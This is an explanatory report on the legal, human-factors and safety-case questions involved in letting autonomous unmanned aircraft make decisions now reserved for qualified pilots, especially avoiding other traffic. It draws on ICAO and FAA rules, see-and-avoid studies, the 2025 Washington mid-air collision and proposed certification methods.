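# Handing Pilots' Decisions to Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft: The Safety Case and Awareness of Traffic

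## Which decisions are reserved for qualified pilots, and why?

Unmanned aircraft, which fly with no pilot on board, range from small camera drones to full-size helicopters and jets. Most still have a pilot, who works from the ground and is responsible for the flight. Engineers are also building aircraft that could fly without the ground pilot, because onboard software would decide how to avoid other traffic or where to land when a plan fails.

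Civil aviation has rested on the notion of a pilot who operates the aircraft from inside it, according to ICAO's *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*. ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, is the United Nations agency that sets common standards for its member states. As a result, some decisions are reserved, meaning that rules or certification assumptions leave them to a qualified pilot. The law names some of these decisions, but others appear in no rule because the people who certified the aircraft assumed a competent human would be there to make them.

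The pressure to hand these decisions over comes largely from cost and from the number of aircraft that companies want to fly. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a dissertation by a serving US Navy officer (Costello, 2020), predicts that the largest military advantage will be lower costs, because an aircraft without a crew needs no crew training and spends fewer of its flying hours on training flights. In civil aviation, *Automation and the Changing Role of the Pilot* (ICAO, 2022), a working paper that Canada and Japan presented to the ICAO Assembly, describes industry plans in which pilots manage whole fleets and automated systems do the traditional flying.

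### Remotely piloted, automated and autonomous flight

A human pilot controls a remotely piloted aircraft from a control station, through a data link. The pilot may steer directly or supervise an autopilot, but either way is in charge and can change what the aircraft does.

Automation is a system carrying out defined tasks with predetermined responses, such as an autopilot holding altitude. US aircraft carriers have a more capable system that lands a jet on a moving deck with no control input from the pilot. Costello classes it as automation because the task is fixed in advance and engineers can measure it. In the main test, testers must show with 95% confidence that the average point where the aircraft's arresting hook touches the deck lies within 15 feet of the intended point. A carrier has to pass again every 24 months. Even after a carrier passes, the pilot guards the controls during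 the approach, ready to take over. The Navy normally restricts the automatic mode to pilots who have completed at least one six-month deployment aboard ship, since a newcomer might not recognise an approach that was going wrong.

Some unmanned aircraft are automated in the same sense. The X-47, a jet-sized demonstrator that landed on a carrier in July 2013, had all its emergency procedures coded in beforehand, and a human could override it. If it lost its link, it would either fly a planned approach to one of three airports or ditch in the ocean. When the Navy's MQ-8 Fire Scout helicopter loses its link, it flies to a planned point and lands there without evaluating the landing point.

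An autonomous system chooses its own response, even in situations that nobody specifically programmed it to handle. An autonomous Fire Scout, for example, would examine its landing point, find a truck parked there and choose another place to land. The onboard software that makes such a choice is the decision engine. Costello distinguishes automated from autonomous systems by determinism. An automated system shows a known behaviour for a known input, whereas nobody can work out an autonomous system's exact behaviour from its inputs. This is slightly too strong, because a decision engine could always give the same output for the same input and still do something unforeseen when it receives an input that no one had considered. The difficulty for an approving authority is that engineers cannot list every response beforehand and check each one.

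ICAO's 2011 circular on unmanned aircraft uses the word differently. It defines an autonomous aircraft as one that does not allow a pilot to intervene in the management of the flight, and then sets fully autonomous operations aside. *Autonomous aircraft*, a glossary entry from Brazil's civil aviation authority, ANAC, reproduces the definition. By ICAO's definition, an aircraft that follows a stored route with no data link is autonomous, though it decides nothing, while one that makes sophisticated decisions under a human veto is not. Costello's distinction is more useful for establishing what a machine must show before it may make decisions.

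Canada and Japan's paper also appended a proposed scale of automation, from level 0, where the crew performs every function, to level 5, where no human takes part and probably none knows what conditions the system is facing. The large step is from level 3, where the crew still monitors whether the automated function is safe and effective, to level 4, where the system performs it without human supervision.

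To make good decisions, a pilot or a decision engine needs an accurate picture of what is going on, usually called situational awareness. Costello quotes the standard definition, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three parts: perceiving what is around you within a given stretch of space and time, understanding what it means, and projecting what it will do next. For example, a pilot approaching a small airfield sees a light aircraft ahead, understands that it is descending towards the same runway, and projects where it will be in half a minute. A failure at any stage can lead to a bad decision. Costello adds that pilots are poor judges of their own awareness, and know its level exactly only when they realise they have none. An unmanned aircraft has to build its picture from sensors, and if those degrade far enough, the picture no longer matches reality.

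Other aircraft are the fastest-moving part of that picture. Detect and avoid technology finds conflicting traffic and takes appropriate action, replacing a pilot's lookout through the window. Cooperative traffic is easier to detect because it broadcasts its position or answers radio queries through a transponder. Non-cooperative traffic does neither, so a sensor on the unmanned aircraft or on the ground has to detect it. The collision-avoidance equipment on airliners relies on transponder signals, so it gives no warning of a glider without a transponder.

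An applicant who wants to hand a pilot's decision to an autonomous system normally has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

### The pilot in command in law

The international starting point is ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024), Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention of 1944. States must notify ICAO where their rules differ, and over the high seas the Annex applies without exception. Every flight has a pilot in command, who has final authority over its safe operation and is responsible for it. The pilot in command is also responsible for following the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not", and so remains responsible when an autopilot is flying. The pilot in command may depart from the rules where safety makes it absolutely necessary.

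Nothing in the Annex's rules relieves the pilot in command of the responsibility to take whatever action "will best avert collision". This includes manoeuvres recommended by the aircraft's own collision-avoidance equipment, which the pilot carries out. A note adds that vigilance for potential collisions matters on every type of flight and in every class of airspace. ICAO rearranged this text in 2006 expressly to emphasise the pilot's responsibility. The *Rules of the Air* (2026) of Oman's Civil Aviation Authority, which incorporate a further ICAO amendment applicable from 26 November 2026, repeat it almost unchanged.

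In United States law, Section 91.3 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes that pilot directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority on it. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in the same part of the code as far as the emergency requires, but must send a written report if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. For US domestic airlines, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* (2013) adds responsibility for the safety of passengers, crew, cargo and aeroplane, and full authority over the rest of the crew.

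Two further sections of the Code of Federal Regulations set out duties towards other aircraft. *Operating near other aircraft* (2011) forbids anyone to fly so close to another aircraft as to create a collision hazard. *Right-of-way rules* (section 91.113) requires each person operating an aircraft to watch for other aircraft and avoid them when the weather permits. This duty, known as see and avoid, applies both under visual flight rules, where pilots navigate and keep apart largely by eye, and under instrument flight rules, where a controller is often separating the traffic as well.

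The same section sets out who gives way. An aircraft in distress has priority over all others. When two aircraft of the same category converge, the one on the right has priority, and in a head-on meeting both turn right. An overtaking aircraft passes on the right. When the categories differ, a balloon has priority over all other aircraft, a glider over powered aircraft, and an airship over other powered aircraft except those towing or refuelling. Aircraft that are landing have priority over those in flight. The aircraft that must give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other "unless well clear".

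To apply these rules, a machine, like a pilot, has to recognise what the other aircraft is and what it is doing, because a balloon, a glider on tow and an aircraft in distress all call for different treatment. A position on a screen is not always enough for this. The rules also give no figure for "well clear". The Annex adds only that the aircraft giving way must take the other's wake turbulence into account. Pilots judge the distance by eye, but a detect-and-avoid system cannot comply until somebody supplies a figure.

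Small drones, which are unmanned aircraft under 55 pounds (25 kg), follow a simpler scheme under Part 107 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and most of the rules above do not apply to them. *Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules* requires a small drone to yield to every other aircraft, however the two approach each other, although regulators have proposed shifting part of that burden to aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The basic Part 107 rules also keep the drone within its operator's sight, so a person still watches for other aircraft.

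### What the reserved decisions are

From these duties, and from ordinary practice in the cockpit, it is possible to name the decisions that a fully autonomous aircraft would have to take over:

- Keeping clear of other traffic. The pilot has to notice the other aircraft, judge whether the two paths conflict, work out who must give way and choose a manoeuvre.
- Accepting visual separation. A controller can pass the job of keeping two aircraft apart to a pilot who reports the other one in sight. The pilot decides whether to take it on, and should refuse if haze or low sun makes it likely that the other aircraft will disappear from view.
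- Choosing a landing place away from an airport, either because the mission calls for it, as with military helicopters, or because an engine has stopped.
- Breaking off an approach. A vehicle may drive into the landing zone, or an automatic landing may start to drift, and the pilot has to notice early enough to climb away.
- Departing from a rule in an emergency.

Costello would not count all of these as matters of judgement. The dissertation treats collision avoidance as a set of black-and-white requirements, such as keeping a given lateral and vertical distance, which an aircraft can meet with data from transponders and existing collision-avoidance equipment. Choosing where to land a helicopter in an unprepared field, by contrast, is a judgement task. The distinction works for cooperative traffic once somebody has fixed the distances, but much less well for the glider without a transponder.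 The aircraft must find the glider and then decide what it is, with no broadcast to help, and human pilots often fail to find such traffic. Avoiding traffic therefore belongs on the list, even if the final manoeuvre is easy to specify.

### Why a person has kept them

Software designers cannot anticipate every situation a system will encounter, which Costello takes as a premise. An aircraft limited to predetermined responses will sooner or later meet off-nominal conditions, meaning failures, surprises and circumstances outside the plan, for which it has no good response. The legal power to break rules in an emergency makes sense on the same premise, since a complete set of rules would need no such exception. The X-47 team coped by limiting the aircraft's task to one small demonstration, with ditching in the ocean as an acceptable last resort, an option that a cargo aircraft over a city does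 not have.

A second reason is to have one identifiable person answer for each flight. In *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper for the standards body ASTM International, Blanks, Cook and colleagues distinguish three things that a human pilot has at once: authority, the power to give orders or make decisions; responsibility, the duty to carry out an assigned task; and accountability, the obligation to answer for what was done. An autopilot already has a little authority and responsibility for narrow functions, but the authors think it logical that only a human or an organisation of humans can be accountable.

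Canada and Japan's paper raises the same difficulty under international law. The Chicago Convention and ICAO's licensing standards presume that pilots are human and assign responsibility for flights on that basis. If no human is involved, it is unclear whether anyone is "in command", whether air traffic control would speak to a pilot or to a system, and who would be liable after an accident. Canada itself holds that a person must remain responsible for the safety of flight operations, however autonomous they become, although "pilot" may stop being the right word for that person.

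Blanks and colleagues supply most of a plausible reply. An airline can send an engine to an outside workshop for overhaul and still be accountable for the work. Similarly, the organisation that operates an autonomous aircraft could be accountable for decisions it delegates to software, provided it can see how the software decides and can configure it to follow the organisation's own procedures.

The emergency power is harder to transfer. Current US rules allow only the pilot in command, not the operating organisation, to deviate from a regulation in flight. Blanks and colleagues suggest that an operator might write contingency actions beforehand and have the regulator approve them, so that the deviation becomes a procedure. They concede that this would mean exercising authority in advance rather than in the moment, and they leave open whether it would count as command. In an opinion they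 cite, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency takes the firmer position that "a human is always in command".

A legislature could settle the question of accountability by naming the operator as the accountable party, but changing the law would not make a decision engine better at handling situations its designers had not imagined. Only evidence about the engine can address that concern, and the existing approval process does not require it. Authorities certify an aircraft as safe on the understanding that a qualified pilot will fly or supervise it, which is the third reason these decisions have stayed with pilots.

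### Two approvals in the US Navy

The US Navy is an unusually clear example of this last point, because different people approve the aircraft and the pilot, on different grounds. Costello describes both processes, drawing on interviews with the officials and commanders who run them.

Approval of the aircraft is an engineering matter. 4.0P, a branch of the Naval Air Systems Command, must grant a flight clearance before naval personnel may operate a new airframe, weapon or piece of software. Specialists in each technical area review the evidence for their part so that an official can see how much risk the Navy is accepting. The evidence can range from an expert's opinion to a large body of test data. For a helicopter that would choose its own landing place, early discussions with 4.0P identified eight areas needing a signature, among them system safety, software engineering, flight controls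 and human interaction with the system.

Flight testing supplies part of that evidence, in two stages. Developmental testing checks the aircraft against its specification under controlled conditions, for instance whether it reaches Mach 1.4 at 10,000 feet in a level acceleration. Operational testing checks whether a fleet crew can do the real job with it. An aircraft can pass developmental testing and still fail operational testing. When 4.0P grants the clearance, it certifies that a qualified pilot can safely carry out the aircraft's mission in it. The engineers do not review the decisions the pilot will make in flight.

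Approval of the pilot covers that remaining part, and Costello calls this approval a trust process. In the helicopter squadrons, the full qualification is helicopter aircraft commander. A pilot arrives from training for a tour of about 36 months and first qualifies as second pilot, with examinations on subjects including the aircraft, weight and balance, and search and rescue procedures. The pilot then flies a syllabus that progresses from simple navigation to complicated tactical events. The full qualification requires at least 500 flight hours in total and 150 in rotary-wing aircraft. A superior may waive these minimums for a pilot of demonstrated ability when the unit's mission requires it, which suggests that the Navy uses flight hours as a proxy for ability, which it cannot measure directly.

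The candidate then faces an oral board. Costello sat in on three, in two squadrons. A typical board lasted two hours and put a junior officer in front of the squadron's second-in-command and several department heads. The gap in rank is meant to create stress. One member asked factual questions, such as the limits on oil pressure at maximum continuous power. The department heads set scenarios to test how the candidate would think when the plan had failed. One squadron commander liked to ask about a request to fly a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery, which has no right answer.

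The board can only make a recommendation, but the commanding officer decides based on whether he or she trusts the candidate to build accurate situational awareness in off-nominal conditions and act sensibly on it. According to Costello, any pilot can complete a simple mission when everything goes as planned.

The Navy's process has obvious weaknesses as a standard for a machine to match. It is subjective, boards vary a good deal from one squadron to another, and squadron leadership changes every 15 months. Costello's evidence for how it works is also limited to a handful of interviews and three boards. Civil licensing relies less on one superior's opinion. But unlike the engineering clearance, the Navy's process examines how a particular decision-maker behaves when the situation is new, which is what matters here, and it does so after months or years of watching that person fly.

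Removing the pilot also removes the commanding officer's approval. The engineering clearance remains, but it certifies that the aircraft is safe when flown by a pilot, and there no longer is one. Blanks and colleagues describe the same problem in civil aviation, where safety comes partly from the design and production of the aircraft and partly from procedures and trained people. As software starts making operational decisions, design assurance has to cover some of what those people assured, and existing engineering standards may not transfer easily.

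In 2020 the Navy had no approved method for certifying an unmanned aircraft to make decisions reserved for qualified pilots. Costello attributes this mainly to the lack of a mature autonomous system that needed certifying, so no official had yet been under pressure to accept the risk. The squadron leaders who took part in the research were interested in an unmanned helicopter and agreed that it was the future, but were glad that certifying it would not be their job. They thought engineers could program one to perform simple tasks, but doubted that it would perform like a qualified aircraft commander when something unplanned happened.

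## How well do human pilots see and avoid other aircraft?

Pilots set a fairly low benchmark for a machine that would take over watching for other aircraft. In flight experiments in good weather, they missed between 8% and 92% of the aircraft that researchers flew close to them. The share they missed depended mostly on the size of the other aircraft and how fast the two approached each other.

### Why lookout fails

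In 1988 two light aircraft collided in good visibility at Coolangatta, Queensland, killing four people. Australia's air safety investigators then reviewed the research on visual lookout. *Limitations of the See-and-Avoid Principle* (Hobbs, 1991) describes seeing and avoiding another aircraft as a series of steps. The pilot must look outside, search the sky, notice an object, look straight at it to identify it, decide whether it is a threat and manoeuvre in time. Each step takes time, and even a conscientious pilot can fail at any of them.

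Pilots look outside only part of the time, and searching the sky is slow. A 1976 study cited by Hobbs found that private pilots in the US spent about half their time looking outside, and an older estimate for airline pilots was about 20%. The eye sees sharply only near the centre of its gaze, and its acuity falls to a quarter five degrees away. It therefore searches in jumps and is effectively blind during each one. The FAA recommended jumps of ten degrees or less, with about a second for each look. At that rate, searching a strip of sky 180 degrees wide and 30 degrees high takes 54 looks, or about 54 seconds, and the traffic moves during that time.

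The other aircraft also looks very small for most of its approach. Hobbs gives the example of a light aircraft and a military jet closing at 600 knots (nautical miles per hour). Three seconds before impact, the oncoming aircraft spans half a degree, about the width of a full moon. Its apparent size doubles each time the remaining time halves, so most of the growth comes too late to help.

An aircraft on a collision course also doesn't appear to move. If two aircraft fly straight towards the same point at constant speeds, each stays at a fixed bearing from the other until they collide. Human vision is good at picking up movement, but the pilot sees only a dot that stays in one place on the windscreen and slowly grows.

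An aircraft on a collision course stays in the same place in the pilot's view, so a window post, a wing or a passenger can hide it throughout its approach. A post wider than the distance between the eyes hides part of the sky completely and leaves other parts visible to only one eye. That eye's blind spot can hide a small aircraft 200 metres away. Posts and dirty glass also make the eyes focus closer, and in an empty blue sky the eyes focus about half a metre away.

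When pilots notice traffic late, it is usually mainly because they had not yet looked in the right place, rather than because of poor eyesight. Andrews points out in *Modeling of Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* that an aircraft on a collision course is normally well above the eye's resolution limit before the pilot notices it. Pilots describe traffic as popping up out of the sky when it has been visible for some time. A sensor that watches the whole field continuously would not have this problem.

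Once a pilot has seen an object, reacting takes about 12.5 seconds, according to military data that the FAA published. The pilot needs about one second to recognise it as an aircraft, five to realise that it is on a collision course and four to decide what to do. Moving the controls takes less than half a second, and the aircraft needs another two seconds to respond. A late manoeuvre can make a collision more likely. Two aircraft that meet head-on with wings level present thin targets to each other, but if both pilots bank so that their wings are at right angles, the area in which the aircraft can touch is much larger.

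### How many seconds a pilot has

Suppose two light aircraft meet head-on, each flying at 120 knots. They close at 240 knots, so a pilot who sees the other aircraft one nautical mile (1.85 km) away has 15 seconds before they collide. Subtracting a reaction time of 12.5 seconds leaves 2.5 seconds.

One nautical mile is a realistic distance at which to expect a pilot to spot another aircraft without being alerted to it. *Unalerted Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* (Andrews, 1991) reports flight tests that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran in 1986 with 24 private and commercial pilots. Each flew a cross-country trip of about 45 minutes with a safety pilot. The pilots believed the study was about workload and knew only that they should call out any traffic they saw. A twin-engined Cessna intercepted them up to three times per trip, passing 500 feet above or below. They saw it in 36 of 64 encounters (56%),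 at a median distance of 0.99 nautical miles.

Many of those sightings came too late. Dividing each sighting distance in Andrews's data by the closing speed shows that pilots had 12.5 seconds or more in only about a third of the 64 encounters.

Andrews fitted the results to a model in which the chance of noticing an aircraft, per second, depends on how large it looks:

λ = βA / r²

Here A is the visible area of the aircraft, r is its distance, and β measures how effectively the pilot searches. A further factor lowers the rate in haze. Adding up the rate over the whole approach gives the probability that the pilot has seen the aircraft by a given moment:

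P = 1 − exp(−∫λ dt)

For pilots with no warning, β was 17,000 per steradian per second. A steradian is a unit for how much of the sky an object covers. At this value, a pilot has a 3.2% chance in any one second of noticing an aircraft one nautical mile away with a visible area of 70 square feet. The table combines the reaction time with Andrews's predictions for an aircraft of that size when visibility is 20 nautical miles.

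| Closing speed | Time left after a sighting at 1 nautical mile | Margin after reacting | Chance that the pilot has seen it 12 seconds before collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 knots | 30 s | 17.5 s | 85% |
| 240 knots | 15 s | 2.5 s | 33% |
| 360 knots | 10 s | none (2.5 s short) | 14% |

A faster aircraft leaves the pilot less time to react at any given distance, and 12 seconds before a collision it is further away and looks smaller than a slower one would. A 1970 estimate that Hobbs cites shows the same pattern, although its figures are more favourable. It estimated that see and avoid prevented 97% of possible collisions at closing speeds of 101 to 199 knots, but only 47% above 400 knots.

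Pilots search much more effectively when they have a traffic alert. *Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition Performance with TCAS II* (Andrews, 1984) describes earlier Lincoln Laboratory tests of pilots who had a traffic display from TCAS II, the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners. Fitting the same model to those flights gives a β of 140,000, so one second of alerted search is as effective as about eight seconds without an alert. If a pilot had that help throughout the 240-knot approach, the 33% chance would rise to about 96%, according to the formula. Among the unalerted pilots, the share of the flight spent looking outside had almost no correlation with how well they searched. Knowing where to look matters far more than looking for longer, but this kind of alert is available only for cooperative traffic.

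### Helicopters and drones

More recent flights suggest that whether a pilot sees another aircraft depends heavily on the type of aircraft and how the two meet. For *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), ASSURE, an alliance of US universities that does research for the FAA, flew with 78 pilots from a flight school in 2023 and 2024. The pilots wore eye-tracking glasses and called out traffic. They saw another light aeroplane in 55 of 60 encounters, but these were all overtaking encounters, with an average closing speed of only 43 knots. They saw a helicopter in 33 of 79 encounters, and in 6 of the 24 where it came head-on. They saw a drone with an 18-foot wingspan in 22 of 50 encounters, at an average distance of about a third of a nautical mile.

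Most of these pilots were in their early twenties, with a median of 180 hours in simple single-engined aircraft, so they may not represent pilots in general. But 41 of the 78 said they had paid more attention to traffic than usual. Andrews's pilots, whose average age was 39, were not much better at spotting a larger aircraft.

Small drones are even harder to see. In *Pilot Visual Detection of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Wallace, Loffi and colleagues (2018) had ten pilots fly a series of five intercepts with a drone that carried a strobe light, and the pilots saw it in 7.7% of them. In *Cleared to Land*, Wallace, Vance and colleagues (2019) put a drone near the final approach path. Pilots saw it on 30% of approaches overall, on half of those where it was moving, and on 13.6% of those where it hovered. They saw the hovering drone from an average of 647 feet away. One of the researchers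 told the Flight Safety Foundation that even the longest sighting distance, 2,342 feet, would leave about 21 seconds to avoid a collision. At the same speed, 647 feet leaves about six. In practice, then, other pilots cannot be relied on to help avoid a collision with a small drone.

### The collision near Washington National Airport

On the night of 29 January 2025 a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

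The helicopter crew was responsible for keeping visual separation from the jet, and NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists their failure to do this effectively as one of several causes. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach path and had failed to act on earlier warnings. One controller was working both the helicopter and local positions, and neither crew received a safety alert. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be, and the helicopter flew above the route's maximum altitude. The NTSB also blamed the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation" to keep traffic moving, without regard for the limits of see and avoid.

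The jet's crew had little chance of making up for this. An NTSB animation described in CBS 58's *Helicopter just barely made contact with jet's wing* reconstructed the view from the cockpit. The aircraft's structure blocked some of the view, and there were lights on the ground along the river. The jet was also turning left towards its runway while the helicopter approached from the right.

The equipment on board did not make up for it either. Aircraft broadcast their positions through a system called ADS-B, and a receiver called ADS-B In lets a crew see the broadcasts of others. The airliner did not have one, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026). The NTSB (2026) told lawmakers that working ADS-B In would have given both crews more time to find each other and helped them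 know where to look.

The board made 50 new recommendations. It asked the FAA to train controllers in the limits of see and avoid, and to keep helicopter routes vertically separate from approach and departure paths. It also wants ADS-B In, with audible alerts, on every aircraft flying where ADS-B broadcasting is already required, and it wants spoken traffic alerts to give the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height. The last two measures would turn unalerted search into alerted search, which Andrews's results suggest is the most effective way to improve lookout.

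### Is "as good as a pilot" good enough?

ASSURE argues for equivalence because the rules already allow two pilots to rely on see and avoid. An unmanned aircraft should therefore not make a dangerous encounter more likely than it is between those two pilots. ASSURE measures this with a risk ratio, the probability of a bad outcome with avoidance divided by the probability without it. The worst outcome in its simulations is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within a small set distance of each other. The simulations use this in place of an actual collision.

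In one standard case, simulated pilots began a normal turn 12 seconds after seeing the other aircraft. When only one of two Cessna pilots was looking out, the risk ratio for near mid-air collisions was 0.775, so lookout prevented less than a quarter of them. When both were looking out, the ratio was 0.584.

Matching a single pilot is therefore not enough for equivalence, because the drone has to make up for the other pilot hardly being able to see it. A Cessna pilot trying to avoid the 18-foot drone had a risk ratio of 0.931, which is almost no protection. If the drone avoided the Cessna as well as one pilot would, and the two chances were independent, the combined ratio would be about 0.72, clearly worse than for two pilots avoiding each other.

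ASSURE concludes that its results support the industry's existing target of 0.30 for non-cooperative traffic. But its simulated pilots met it only under generous assumptions, such as both turning at three times the normal rate within six seconds of a sighting. A machine that met the target would do considerably better than the simulated pilots did in the standard case.

There is a good argument for requiring unmanned aircraft to avoid traffic better than human pilots do, not just as well. Hobbs points out that the number of possible collision pairs grows much faster than the number of aircraft. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. If unmanned aircraft multiply and each encounter stays as risky as it is now, there will be more collisions. Hobbs thinks Australia's good record probably owed as much to light traffic and luck as to pilots' lookout, and the investigators considered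 see and avoid completely unsuitable as the main way of separating scheduled flights. ASSURE accepts that its simulations may need updating as more unmanned aircraft fly.

Australia's aviation regulator refused to rule out relying on unalerted lookout alone to protect a scheduled flight, because providing controlled airspace everywhere would take resources out of proportion to the risk. It also thought that critics had underestimated the benefits of lookout.

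Another objection is that these experiments measure only part of what pilots do. Controllers gave Andrews's pilots no traffic information, but in normal flying a pilot can learn where to look from a radio call, and Hobbs expects such a call to help about as much as a TCAS alert. Pilots also learn what to expect. After meeting the helicopter a few times, some of ASSURE's pilots began to predict where it would be. Pilots make allowances for each other too. In one incident report that Hobbs reprints, an instructor saw another aircraft cut into an airfield circuit, moved out and slowed down to give it room, and later manoeuvred behind it when the two came into conflict again. A sensor with a longer range than the human eye would not provide any of this by itself.

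These other contributions are not reliable either. Pilots under air traffic control may look out less because they assume the controller will keep them apart, and the Australian regulator worried that compulsory radio calls had a similar effect. The pilots of two aircraft that collided near Mangalore, Australia, in 2020 were separating themselves by radio and, where possible, by eye, according to the ATSB, the country's transport safety bureau. The crews at Washington also had a controller and a published helicopter route.

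"As good as a pilot" is too low a standard if it means only as good as one pilot at spotting traffic by eye without warning. A fairer comparison would be with two pilots who have radios and traffic alerts and who adjust to each other, but none of these experiments measured how often such a pair avoids a collision. Until someone does, a machine can outperform the pilots in these experiments at sighting aircraft and still lack something that pilots contribute to avoiding collisions.

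## What must a safety case argue before a decision is handed over?

Before approving the handover of a decision, the authority needs reasons to think that the whole aircraft will keep avoiding traffic in service, including in encounters that nobody tested. A safety case gives those reasons as claims, arguments and evidence. A detector would not by itself justify the handover, even if it beat every pilot in the lookout experiments.

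A claim is a statement that is true or false, for example that a radar detects light aircraft 20 nautical miles away. Evidence is a record of what people measured, calculated or observed, such as flight test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of step in an argument. An evidential step leads from evidence to a small claim, and reviewers must judge whether the evidence is strong enough. A reasoning step combines small claims into a larger one. It should be logically valid, so that anyone who accepts the small claims must accept the larger one.

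Current standards for aviation software specify the tasks developers must do and the evidence they must produce, but leave the safety argument implicit. Alves and colleagues accept that this practice has produced safe aircraft. However, nobody really understands which parts of it make the aircraft safe, so it is hard to know what can safely change for a new kind of software.

### An example: choosing an avoiding manoeuvre

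A safety case would need at least five premises to support the claim that, in a particular airspace, "the aircraft may choose its own avoiding manoeuvre".

| Premise | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements capture the pilot's task | A list that traces each legal duty and customary practice to a requirement, reviewed by pilots and controllers | Pilots do something useful that nobody wrote down |
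| The aircraft's awareness is sufficient | Flight tests of the sensors with the traffic, weather and closing speeds expected there | The sensors miss a glider, or place it far from its true position |
| Its choices stay within limits | Mathematical analysis, simulation, and tests of whatever enforces the limits | The limits are wrong, or the aircraft cannot avoid a collision without crossing one |
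| It notices when it loses awareness | Tests in which engineers deliberately degrade or disable sensors | A faulty sensor reports an empty sky, which looks the same as a sky that really is empty |
| The fallback is safe | Analysis and tests of the fallback from every situation in which it could begin | The aircraft climbs or turns into traffic that it can no longer detect |

All five have to be true. If a reviewer were 99% sure of each one, and the doubts were independent, they would be only about 95% sure that all five were true. For comparison, certification rules for large aircraft require that no catastrophic failure be expected during the operational life of all aircraft of one type.

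### Turning a pilot's duties into requirements

Aircraft design rules often mention a pilot, and an industry white paper proposes a way to apply them when no pilot is on board. In *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 "Pilot" and "Flightcrew" Requirements*, Cook, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) identify the hazard that each US rule for smaller aeroplanes was meant to prevent. They then require the aircraft to prevent that hazard, whether a person or an automated system does the work. For example, some rules refer to a "pilot of average skill" to ensure that the aircraft consistently achieves the performance given in its manual, which a manufacturer can demonstrate with simulations and flight tests.

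About 41% of the rules Cook and colleagues examined concern information passing to or from the crew. They consider such rules inapplicable to the aircraft if a function is fully automated and leaves nobody on board with duties. That makes sense for the layout of a cockpit display, but the decision engine still needs the information that the pilot used to get by looking out, so the applicant has to write a new requirement for the sensors. The white paper also excludes command authority and operating approvals. Right-of-way rules are operating rules, so this method covers the design of the aircraft better than the pilot's task of avoiding traffic.

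An assumption near the top of an argument can also become an unproved requirement lower down. In *Argument-Based Airworthiness Assurance of Small UAS*, Denney and Pai developed a preliminary safety case for a 1,000-pound unmanned helicopter. One hazard they list is a failure to detect and avoid an intruding aircraft, and the matching requirement is to detect aircraft "at a sufficient range". Somebody must choose that range based on how fast other aircraft fly in the area, and that speed may itself be an assumption.

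Denney and Pai draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard kind of diagram with separate boxes for claims, evidence and assumptions. They define assumptions as intentionally unsubstantiated assertions. They assume, for example, that the search for hazards was complete and correct. If it wasn't, the claim that the operators have dealt with every hazard has little support. The diagram makes such assumptions easy to find, but the applicant still has to trace each one to a measurement or make someone responsible for checking it in service.

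### Costello's eight steps

Costello proposed a method for certifying a decision engine, and Navy clearance officials agreed that it was a possible way forward. It has eight steps:

1. Define the requirements that a pilot normally meets, together with clearance officials, testers and the commanders who qualify pilots. Write them up as a specification.
2. Set the clearance envelope, the limits within which the system may choose freely. At the edge, it must revert to predetermined behaviour.
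3. Analyse the specification to make sure that it meets the requirements.
4. Develop a protocol, or set of control laws, that engineers can trace back to the verified specification.
5. Run a limited set of simulations to check that the system chooses freely only inside the envelope. This reduces the risk before anyone flies it.
6. Design the flight tests. Most existing techniques assume that a pilot is testing an unproven system, so testers need new ones.
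7. Carry out the developmental and operational tests.
8. Report the results in full.

With a clearance envelope, officials can certify what an aircraft will not do and leave its other choices open, whereas a normal flight clearance verifies what the aircraft will do under various conditions. The limits for avoiding traffic might be a minimum height, a boundary on the map, a maximum bank angle and a minimum distance from other aircraft.

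The minimum distance from other aircraft is much harder to enforce than the other limits. An aircraft can measure its own height and bank angle, but it has to detect another aircraft before it can measure the distance between them. Keeping that distance may also require a manoeuvre. An aircraft that flies straight on while a glider approaches may stay within its height, boundary and bank limits right up to the collision. The envelope therefore has to include a requirement to move away in time, which the aircraft can meet only if its sensors have detected the glider.

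The analysis in steps 3 and 4 can show that the protocol follows the specification, but not that the specification describes what a good pilot does. Costello tries to address this by involving commanders at the start and testing in flight at the end. However, no single task in the dissertation goes through all eight steps. Costello applies every step except simulation to choosing a helicopter landing place, and simulates a different task, deciding when an aircraft should withdraw from an approaching threat.

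### Enforcing the limits in flight

Run-time assurance can enforce the envelope in flight. A trusted monitor watches the decision engine and switches to a fallback when the engine is about to cross a limit. ASTM's standard practice F3269 covers this arrangement for unmanned aircraft whose software is too complex to verify by conventional methods. Costello and Adams (2023) summarise its 2017 edition in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems*.

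In the design they describe, the monitor checks the engine's inputs, for instance whether a sensor reading is within the expected range and changes at a plausible rate. It also checks the engine's commands before they reach the flight controls. If a command is outside the limits, the monitor may report an error or replace the command with a safe one. Because the monitor is deterministic, engineers can certify it under existing standards for critical software, even if they cannot fully verify the engine.

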